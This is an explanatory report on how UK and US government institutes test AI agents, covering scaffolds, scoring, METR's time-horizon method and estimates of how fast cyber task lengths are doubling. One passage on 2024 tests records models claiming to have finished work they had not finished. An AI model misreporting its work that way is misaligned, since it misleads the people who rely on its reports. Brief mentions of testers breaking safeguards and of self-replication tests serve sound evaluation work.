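# What government tests show about AI agents: task length, autonomy and reliability

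## Who tests AI agents for governments, and how does a test work?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal by itself. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent can open a file, run a program, read the error message and try something else. Since November 2023 government institutes, first in Britain and then in the United States, have tested successive models as agents to see how much work they can finish alone. Governments want to know this because the skills an agent uses to repair a web server could also help it carry out a cyber-attack or act in ways its operators would find hard to control.

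### The institutes and their names

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Much of that work is on cyber security, chemistry and biology. Separate tests cover what AISI calls autonomy skills. These tests include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication (an AI system copying itself onto other computers).

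Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the US government's institute for measurement and standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI in documents from 2024) and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name changed again in autumn 2026. According to its official page under the new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses foreign models, especially Chinese ones. According to a NIST presentation (2026), CAISI also chairs a taskforce through which the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and other agencies lend specialists to the testing.

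The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. Both also work with counterparts abroad through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records a meeting of the network in Seoul in July 2026. The network has also run joint testing exercises. UK AISI describes the third, in July 2025, as an attempt to build common practice for testing agents, and its purpose was to improve the methods. Almost all the published scores come from the British and American institutes.

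### What the companies let them test

Government testers get access to models through agreements with the companies that make them. AISI normally uses an API, a connection over which its staff send text to the company's servers and receive the model's replies, sometimes before the model's public release. CAISI's early agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major American developers now give the centre early access. CIO Dive noted that assessment under the new agreements continues after a model goes on sale. AISI also tests models both before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

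Institutes that get early access to a model have little time to test it, and the model may be unfinished. The version of OpenAI's o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested in late 2024 often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. Staff had to adjust their prompts and add simple ways of recovering from errors, and their joint report made no claims about any other version (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Developers save many versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and these can differ in ability. After its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, which scored higher on the same cyber tests. A published score therefore applies to one checkpoint on one date, even if the model's commercial name stays the same.

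Some of the models that the institutes test have weakened safeguards or none. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many security tasks look like harmful requests. If a model refuses a task, the run counts as a failure and lowers its score, whether or not it could do the task. AISI staff found refusals among the quality problems when they analysed 6,390 records of agent tests for UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Under the 2026 agreements, companies will often supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI's partners also waive their terms of service so that CAISI staff may try to break any remaining safeguards. Scores from these tests show what a model can do, which may be more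 than an ordinary customer can get from it.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a test designer gives an AI agent a folder of twelve files, one for each month, with the daily rainfall at a weather station. The agent is asked to find the wettest day of the year and submit its date. Eleven files use millimetres, but the October file uses inches, which only a note at the top mentions. The right answer is 14 October, and the designer has stored it out of the agent's reach.

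A model by itself can only produce text. Software called a scaffold gives it tools and instructions and keeps it working in a loop. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a simple version of this loop in their joint report on an upgraded release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything done so far. The model usually replies with some reasoning and then a proposed action. The scaffold turns that action into a command and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It then adds the result to the record and repeats the loop.

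In the rainfall task, the agent might first list the files, then write a short program to find the largest number, which is 48, on 3 March. A careless agent submits 3 March, but a better one notices that no October reading exceeds 3, opens the file, finds the note and converts the October readings from inches to millimetres. The 2.6 inches that fell on 14 October come to 66 millimetres, so it submits that date.

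One complete attempt of this kind is called a run, and the full record of what the agent wrote and did is the transcript. In AISI's tests, a transcript would often fill dozens of pages. A run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. The limit is usually a token budget, which caps how much text the agent may read and write, counted in word fragments called tokens. The scaffold sends the growing record back to the model at every step, so a run uses tokens faster as it gets longer. The joint tests of 2024 mostly capped the number of messages instead, at 100 for each attempt at the American security tasks.

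A small program scores the answer automatically by comparing the submitted date with the stored one and awarding 1 or 0. Where a task allows partial credit, AISI counted a score above 80% as a success. Automatic scoring is quick and consistent, but it can mark a good answer wrong because of a minor detail. In the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents sometimes found the right solution to a security task but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. AISI staff identified these cases by hand and counted them as correct. They did not read every transcript from the software tasks, so similar errors may remain there.

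A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so AISI usually runs each task ten times. If seven of the ten runs on the rainfall task end with the right date, the success rate on that task is 70%. The success rate on a set of tasks is the average over the tasks. Many results from 2024 use a more generous measure, Pass@10, which is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in ten attempts. If an agent solves one task in seven of ten runs, a second task once and a third never, its average success rate is 27%, while its Pass@10 is 67%. Pass@10 suits work where a user can easily check the result and try again, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed the first time.

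Before the scored runs, staff try the scaffold on a separate development set of tasks and fix whatever holds the model back, such as a confusing prompt or a tool that times out. Without this step, a low score might reflect a faulty set-up.

### Tasks, simulated networks and question sets

The rainfall exercise is a self-contained task with one goal, a small environment and an answer that a program can check. Most government agent tests take this form. The standard format in security testing is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in a computer system. AISI later used its collection of such tasks to estimate the time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability.

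In other tests, the agent works in a large simulated environment and must complete a long chain of steps that build on one another. The main example is the cyber range, a mock computer network. Failing an early step can keep the agent from attempting any later ones, which seldom happens when the tasks are separate.

Question sets work differently from agent tasks. The model answers from what it knows, and a grader marks the answer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote for the US centre. High marks show that a model knows the subject, but not that it can use that knowledge through fifty steps, notice a mistake at the twentieth and recover. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the public summary of that test, lists question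 answering and agent tasks as separate techniques, but they overlap somewhat. CAISI gave the model a programming tool for some of its biology questions, and AISI's agent tasks include questions that require browsing the web.

### What the tests of 2024 found

UK AISI published its first agent results in May 2024. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covered five publicly available models, identified only by colour. AISI ran agent tests on three of them and grouped the tasks by how long a human software expert would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take the expert less than an hour, and the agent could use up to 300,000 tokens on each. Long tasks, such as building a web application, could take the expert four to twenty hours, and the agent could use up to 10 million tokens. The Purple and Blue models completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks and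 none of the long ones. The Green model completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and AISI did not test it on the long ones.

The transcripts showed that the models often made small mistakes on short tasks, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they began with good plans but did not test their solutions enough or failed to correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported finishing parts of the work that they had not finished.

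The joint tests at the end of the year were larger and named the models. CAISI used 40 public challenges from professional-level security competitions and a set of exercises in which the agent had to improve a machine-learning model. AISI used 47 security tasks, 32 of them private. It also used a suite of software and reasoning tasks, just over half of which it adapted from METR, a non-profit that measures AI autonomy. Experts sorted the security tasks by the skill they demand. A "technical non-expert" has some technical background but little or no security knowledge, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. The December report on o1 also gave new results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that model has two sets of scores.

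| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November report | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December report | o1, December report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 security challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| AISI: security tasks, technical non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| AISI: security tasks, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% | 46% | 46% in the summary, 36% in the results section |
| AISI: software engineering (average success rate) | 66% | 67% | 50% |
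| AISI: machine learning (average success rate) | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| CAISI: improving a machine-learning model (0% = no improvement, 100% = best human result) | 57% | 49% | 48% |

The two columns for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that a difference of eight or ten points between two models is weak evidence that one is better. The model was nominally the same in both, yet its apprentice-level score rose by ten points and its machine-learning improvement score fell by eight. The apprentice-level score rests on only 13 or 14 tasks, so solving one more task raises it by about seven points. For the machine-learning improvement test, CAISI had changed the limit on each attempt from 60 messages to 100 messages or two hours of tool use.

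On CAISI's 40 challenges, o1 was clearly ahead of the other models. All the models faced the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any other model solved, plus three that none of the others could. It is less certain that o1 would lead on other tasks, because its ten-point lead over the next-best models is not much larger than the standard error of about eight points, which reflects how much the score might change with a different choice of tasks.

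The same challenges give a hint of how ability depends on task length. The competition organisers had recorded how long the first human team took to solve each one, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. No model in either report solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes. The teams varied in size and competed under different rules, so 75 minutes does not measure how long one expert would need.

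Much of the apparent progress on AISI's own long tasks during 2024 comes from a change of definition. No model succeeded on them in May, while in December o1 had an average success rate of 12% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22%. By then AISI counted any task of an hour or more as long, and most of the successes came from one programming task of about an hour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on that task in 20% of its runs in the November report and 60% in the December one. No model completed the suite's one six-hour task in any run. It asked for an efficient program to remove duplicates from a large dataset. AISI staff who read Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts saw that it tried a greater variety of solutions than the other models but never tested its program on a small part of the data first. Insufficient testing had also been a common fault in May.

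Both institutes cautioned that their figures may be too low, because they spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. A user with more money could give an agent more attempts or a better scaffold.

### What reaches the public

The two joint reports of 2024 are unusually open. They give success rates for individual tasks and name the model beside each score, though AISI left its biology findings out of both. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published a year later, covers far more models but is less specific. In it, UK AISI aggregates results, does not label models or companies in the charts, and withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Keeping tasks private also stops developers from training a model on the answers, even by accident. But outsiders cannot rerun the tests or check which model a point on a curve represents. Each point is dated by the model's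 first release, but AISI tested a later checkpoint of some models from before 2025, and it warns that the charts may therefore understate the pace of improvement.

The American agreements provide for CAISI and the developers to share results confidentially. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The published results are therefore a selection, made by institutes that depend on the companies' cooperation and have security reasons to withhold some results.

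In 2026, UK AISI became more specific about which models it tests. It now names them in its published cyber evaluations, including Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in July 2026 it issued a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

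## How is the length of task an agent can finish measured?

A success rate of 70% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. Success rates also date quickly, because within a year or two the best models solve nearly everything in a given set of tasks, and testers move on to a harder set on which every score is lower. In March 2025 METR, the non-profit whose tasks AISI had adapted for its 2024 tests, proposed a common scale called the time horizon. It expresses a model's ability as a length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used it to compare models from GPT-2 (2019), with a 50% time horizon of two seconds, to o3 (2025), with one of about 110 minutes. AISI adopted the method for its cyber tests.

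### From human times to a curve

Testers begin by timing people. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years' experience on average. These professionals worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If three experts solved the rainfall task described earlier in 6, 12 and 24 minutes, its length would be 12 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 14. Among METR's own tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, and rewriting a program for testing share trades so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours.

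The agent then attempts each task several times (eight in METR's original study), and the testers count each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set a pass mark at the level of human performance.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. To describe the decline, an analyst fits an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to the results, using the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale the step from 5 to 10 minutes is as wide as the step from 5 to 10 hours, so the fit treats every doubling of length as the same increase in difficulty. The formula is

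P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h50)^b)

Here P(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human time t. The 50% time horizon is h50. When t equals h50, the expression in brackets is 1 + 1, so the probability is one half. The slope, b, determines how sharply success falls with task length. The analyst uses software to find the values of h50 and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR also gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

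The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For P(t) to be 0.8, (t / h50)^b must be 1/4, and therefore

h80 = h50 × 4^(−1/b)

Examiners have long used curves of this kind to score school and psychological tests, but they work out a question's difficulty from people's answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on the time humans need to complete it, so it can calculate each model's horizon separately, and adding a new model does not change the results for the old ones.

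### Sixteen minutes at 80%

In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes. AISI did not include the slope, so any 50% figure for this model rests on an assumption. With a slope of 1, 4^(−1/b) is a quarter, and the 50% horizon is four times 16 minutes, or 64 minutes. Other slopes fit the published 16 minutes equally well but lead to very different predictions for longer tasks:

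| Assumed slope (b) | 50% horizon | Predicted success on a 2-minute task | Predicted success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 minutes | 99.6% | 2% |
| 1 | 64 minutes | 97% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 161 minutes | 93% | 44% |

METR's results give some idea of which slopes are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.8. METR (2026) examined its modelling assumptions in March and reported a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6. For the cyber tasks, UK AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models' 50% horizon had passed an hour by mid-2025. A slope of 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, would be hard to reconcile with that, although AISI was then using somewhat different task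 times.

The slope matters because the 50% and 80% horizons are read from the same curve. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the curve flattens, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR showed how strong this effect can be by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

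A few long tasks can also pull the curve away from the results. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, although its published 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The model had solved no tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

Critics and METR disagree about how much the choice of curve distorts the 80% figure, the one AISI now reports. When METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models, the 80% horizon rose by up to 100% and the 50% horizon fell by up to 35%. A reanalysis of the same data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The sixteen-minute figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate, useful for comparing models that AISI has measured in the same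 way.

### From horizons to a doubling time

With horizons for two models, the doubling time follows from the dates between them:

doubling time = elapsed months × ln 2 / ln(h2 / h1)

If, for example, the best model's horizon rises from 12 to 36 minutes in ten months, it has tripled, and the doubling time is 10 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 6.3 months. With more than two models, the analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which amounts to fitting an exponential curve to the horizons. AISI includes only models that were the most capable of their time. That leaves few data points, but its February 2026 estimate of the doubling time, 4.7 months, stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out.

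The formula uses only the ratio of the horizons, so some errors cancel. If the experts in the example had all taken twice as long as they should have, the true horizons would be 6 and 18 minutes and the doubling time would still be 6.3 months. Errors from the choice of tasks partly cancel too, because a task that is unusually hard for its length tends to be hard for every model. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any single model.

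An error that grows with task length does not cancel out of the doubling time. If the 12 minutes in the example were right but the 36 minutes should have been 24, the doubling time would be ten months. This is a practical concern because testers have the fewest human timings for their longest tasks. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) acknowledged that a consistent error in the lengths of its long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

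### The tasks behind AISI's figures

UK AISI calls its self-contained security tasks the narrow cyber suite. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, they cover vulnerability research, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), web security and cryptography. In a July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, AISI used 70 of these tasks and gave each model five attempts at each. The tasks span four skill levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner (three to ten years of professional experience) and expert (at least ten years). A task's level describes who could do it but doesn't determine its time horizon, which depends on how long the task would take. A task can demand rare knowledge and still be short.

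In December 2025, AISI based its published trend entirely on experts' estimates of task length. By May 2026, it had timed experts on over a third of the tasks and still relied on estimates for the rest. It had also changed its main measure from 50% to 80% success, so the December and May horizons measure different things, even for the same model. AISI left the large simulated networks out of the calculation because it had only two of them at the time.

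Each run has a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the agents use a simple scaffold. AISI keeps these conditions fixed so that it can compare models over time, and it accepts that they understate what a model could do with more. METR, by contrast, gave its models enough tokens for their success rates to level off, so METR and AISI horizons of the same length do not describe the same ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method to 291 cyber tasks. In that study, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget rose from two to ten million.

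AISI calculates error bands for its horizons with a technique called the hierarchical bootstrap. A computer draws tasks at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many tasks as the original suite. Some tasks are therefore drawn more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, the computer samples runs in the same way, then it fits a new curve and records the horizon. AISI repeats this 1,000 times, and the range containing the central 95% of the horizons is the outer band. With a suite of 70 tasks, any particular task is missing from about 37% of the repeats. If leaving out one or two tasks changes the horizon a lot, the band will be wide.

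The uncertainty bands are wider where there are few tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six in every run, within the token limit. This shows that its horizon is long, but with almost no failures it is hard to estimate the task length at which success begins to fall, so the upper end of the band becomes very high. METR has had the same problem with a larger set of tasks. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and it now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

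Adding tasks helps, but it also changes the measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had to recalculate many models' horizons, and most of the new estimates stayed within their earlier error ranges. The bootstrap accounts for variation in which tasks and runs are sampled, but it does not account for error in the human times.

### What a time horizon does not mean

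A 16-minute time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a short horizon may also run for hours without making progress.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user does not know in advance which kind a new task is, and trying again helps only with tasks that the agent sometimes solves. AISI's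 80% is also an average over tasks, so an agent's success rate on a particular task may be higher or lower.

METR also defines length more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. For METR, a long task is one whose parts depend on each other, such as repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes a new fault.

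Horizons can also differ widely between fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. AISI accordingly limits its claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cyber tasks like those in its suite, attempted with 2.5 million tokens per task.

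### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The method relies on timings and estimates of how long tasks take humans, and both are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. So a task that AISI's experts estimate at one hour could plausibly take 20 minutes or three hours.

Errors in estimated task lengths can bias the results. The tasks listed as longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated, which lengthens the 50% horizon of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would cut the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. The bias runs the other way at 80%. If a tester labels a hard three-hour task as a half-hour one, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a short task. METR thinks its 80% horizons may be about 20% too short as a result. AISI uses 80%,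 so if its tasks behave like METR's, this error would make its estimates too low rather than too high. METR stresses that both corrections are very uncertain.

Task lengths are also biased because they are based only on successful human attempts. On METR's tasks of a minute or longer, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Leaving out people who ran out of time or gave up makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same calculation to their human testers as to the models, the humans had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours on each task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on, and some lacked the right expertise. Neither problem makes a task harder for a model, so it is fair not to count every failure, but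 the bias remains, and METR has less confidence in the lengths of its longer tasks.

Experts also differ in speed, and the largest differences come from familiarity with the work. METR asked outside contractors to fix faults in its own software that its staff had already fixed. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fault took a member of staff 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the staff's. A one-hour task in these tests is therefore an hour's work for a skilled newcomer, and may take someone who knows the system only a few minutes. AISI's cyber tasks are self-contained, which should narrow the gap. However, AISI says other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed.

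A deeper objection is that people and models find different things hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples, and notes that some tasks are quick for people but difficult for AI, while others would take a person extremely long and an AI very little time. AISI accepts this and calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance. It still measures tasks by how long they take people because it considers this more objective than the alternatives and can use it to track autonomy from year to year.

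Other evidence supports AISI's choice. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported that, across 211 of METR's tasks and 78 of its own, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises steadily with the time a human expert needs. Agents need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task. Human time thus predicts how much work a task takes an agent, at least among tasks that agents can solve, but it is less useful for explaining why an agent never solves some of the others.

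The alternatives to time horizons also have weaknesses. METR's review considers reporting an agent's score at a fixed cost, or the cost of reaching a fixed score. Neither requires timing people, but neither helps predict how the agent will do on tasks outside the test. A time horizon can help with that to the extent that it stays similar across different kinds of task. It also requires tasks at which people still have an advantage. Once agents do better than people at every level of spending, METR expects some comparisons with human effort to become undefined or uninformative. It suggests that testers could still compare what a person and an agent each cost to reach the same result.

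## How fast has the length of tasks grown?

Between early 2023 and spring 2026, the security tasks that the best agents could finish alone grew from a few minutes of expert work to many hours. The rate of growth is less certain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. Two models it tested later performed far above both trends.

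### From minutes to an hour

The earliest figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, in which UK AISI reviewed two years of tests. On well-defined software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 22% success rate on tasks of an hour or more in December 2024 fits this rise, although AISI may not have used the same tasks throughout.

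The horizon probably grew by more than the eightfold rise in the success rate, from 5% to 40%. On the logistic curve, the odds of success on a task (successes divided by failures) are (h50 / t)^b. If the slope b is 1, the odds rise in proportion to the horizon. A success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which are almost 13 times higher. The horizon would therefore have grown almost 13-fold in about 19 months, doubling roughly every five months. This estimate is rough because AISI gave neither a slope nor a doubling time for its software tasks. A flatter curve would imply faster growth.

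For cyber tasks, AISI calculated the horizon directly. The length of task that the best model completed half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months and called that doubling time an upper bound, so the horizon may have grown faster. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 11-fold over the roughly 28 months, for example from six minutes to 68.

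### Progress by skill level

AISI also sorts its security tasks by the professional experience they require, so it can track progress without timing people. In late 2023, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By the time of the December 2025 report, they averaged 50%. The apprentice-level scores in the 2024 joint reports are not comparable because they are Pass@10 scores. The December 2025 report's summary describes an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience, but its glossary gives one to three years.

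No model completed any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards and ranked it among the strongest models it had tried on cyber tasks.

The expert scores are hard to compare with the apprentice ones. AISI let recent models use up to 50 million tokens on each practitioner or expert task, but only 2.5 million on each easier one. There are also few expert tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks, of which 18 are at the technical non-expert level, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and only 8 expert. Solving one more expert task on every attempt therefore raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. The full suite had grown to 96 tasks by July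 2026, which may have eased this problem.

Mythos Preview's results illustrate that tasks requiring more skill don't always take longer. The model solved all six of AISI's longest tasks in every run with 2.5 million tokens, yet failed more than a quarter of its runs on expert tasks with 50 million. AISI received a newer checkpoint between the two reports, which may account for part of the difference. Any failures the checkpoint doesn't explain must have come on tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

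### Why the estimate changed

The estimates published so far differ in several ways at once:

| Who made the estimate | Tasks | Models released since | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI from METR's data, May 2026, without Mythos Preview | Mainly software | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
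| AISI from METR's data, May 2026, with Mythos Preview | Mainly software | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.0 months | 8 times |

Over two years, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would grow 8-fold if it doubled every eight months and 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

AISI's switch from 50% to 80% success explains little of this, because the doubling time estimated in November was eight months at both levels. The two doubling times should match if the slope of the logistic curve stays the same from model to model, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

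The time window matters much more. The November estimate starts in early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step in writing, which helps an agent keep track of a long task. A line fitted to the whole period averages the slower growth before these models appeared with the faster growth afterward.

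Both estimates could be right, by rough arithmetic. An eight-month doubling time gives 3.5 doublings in the 28 months to mid-2025. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months during the last eight of those months, 1.7 of the doublings happened then. That leaves 1.8 doublings for the first 20 months, or one every 11 months. On these figures, the pace more than doubled when reasoning models arrived.

An analyst who picks the starting date after seeing the data can exaggerate a change of pace by starting where the line gets steeper. AISI chose its date because a new kind of model had come onto the market, a reason that did not depend on the chart. METR's results show a similar change. In January 2026, METR described its original trend as a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, compared with the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for the period since late 2024.

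The effects of other changes are harder to separate. More models came out between November and February, and AISI replaced some of its experts' estimates with measured times. AISI has not published a calculation that changes one factor at a time, so the share of the revision that reflects faster progress is unknown. The new window and the arrival of reasoning models probably account for most of the revision.

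In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both earlier trends. It said it could not tell whether they marked a new trend, and it did not give a third doubling time.

### How firm is the 4.7-month estimate?

When AISI recalculated the doubling time leaving out one model at a time, it got results from 4.1 to 5.0 months. These correspond to fivefold to eightfold growth a year, so the finding of rapid growth does not depend on any single model. But the check covers only the models before Mythos Preview. It also uses the same tasks, starting date and exponential curve each time, so an error in any of these would affect every result.

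As a second check, AISI calculated the doubling time from METR's 80% horizons for the leading models from o1-preview (OpenAI's first reasoning model) onwards, and got 4.2 months. METR had written its own tasks, timed its own experts and given the models more tokens. Since this estimate is still close to the one from AISI's data, the fast growth is unlikely to be due only to AISI's choice of tasks.

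The agreement is weaker evidence on other points, because the two sets of results have a lot in common. Both organisations measure difficulty by how long tasks take people, and both fit the same kind of curve. They tested many of the same models, and AISI applied the same starting point and success level to both sets of results. The subjects also overlap, since METR's suite includes cyber security tasks alongside software engineering and machine learning.

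If METR and AISI both made the same mistake, their results would still agree. The most worrying possibility is that both misjudge how long the longest tasks take people. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has only a few timings for its six. If experts tend to overestimate those lengths, both trends will look too steep. METR also found that its trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

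Both suites also consist of self-contained tasks with answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI companies have made their largest gains on such tasks, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is easier to apply where software can verify the result. Close agreement between the two suites may therefore be weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at other work.

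### When the longest tasks become too easy

Mythos Preview has a perfect record on AISI's six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore has almost no failures on long tasks from which to estimate either model's time horizon.

A perfect score on six tasks leaves an agent's time horizon very uncertain. Suppose that each task takes ten hours, and that an agent either always solves a given task or never does. An agent able to solve 80% of all ten-hour security tasks would have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six (0.8^6 = 0.26), and one able to solve 99% would have a 94% chance. Either could plausibly get a perfect score, but their horizons are very different. On a curve with a slope of 1, the first agent's 80% horizon is ten hours, while the second's is almost 250 hours, or about six working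 weeks.

The result does rule out much weaker agents, because one that could solve only half of all ten-hour tasks would solve all six less than 2% of the time. AISI can therefore be fairly confident that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the earlier trends, but it cannot say by how much.

UK AISI can still calculate time horizons for now because its limit of 2.5 million tokens makes the models fail more often. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. However, AISI later showed that raising such limits changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

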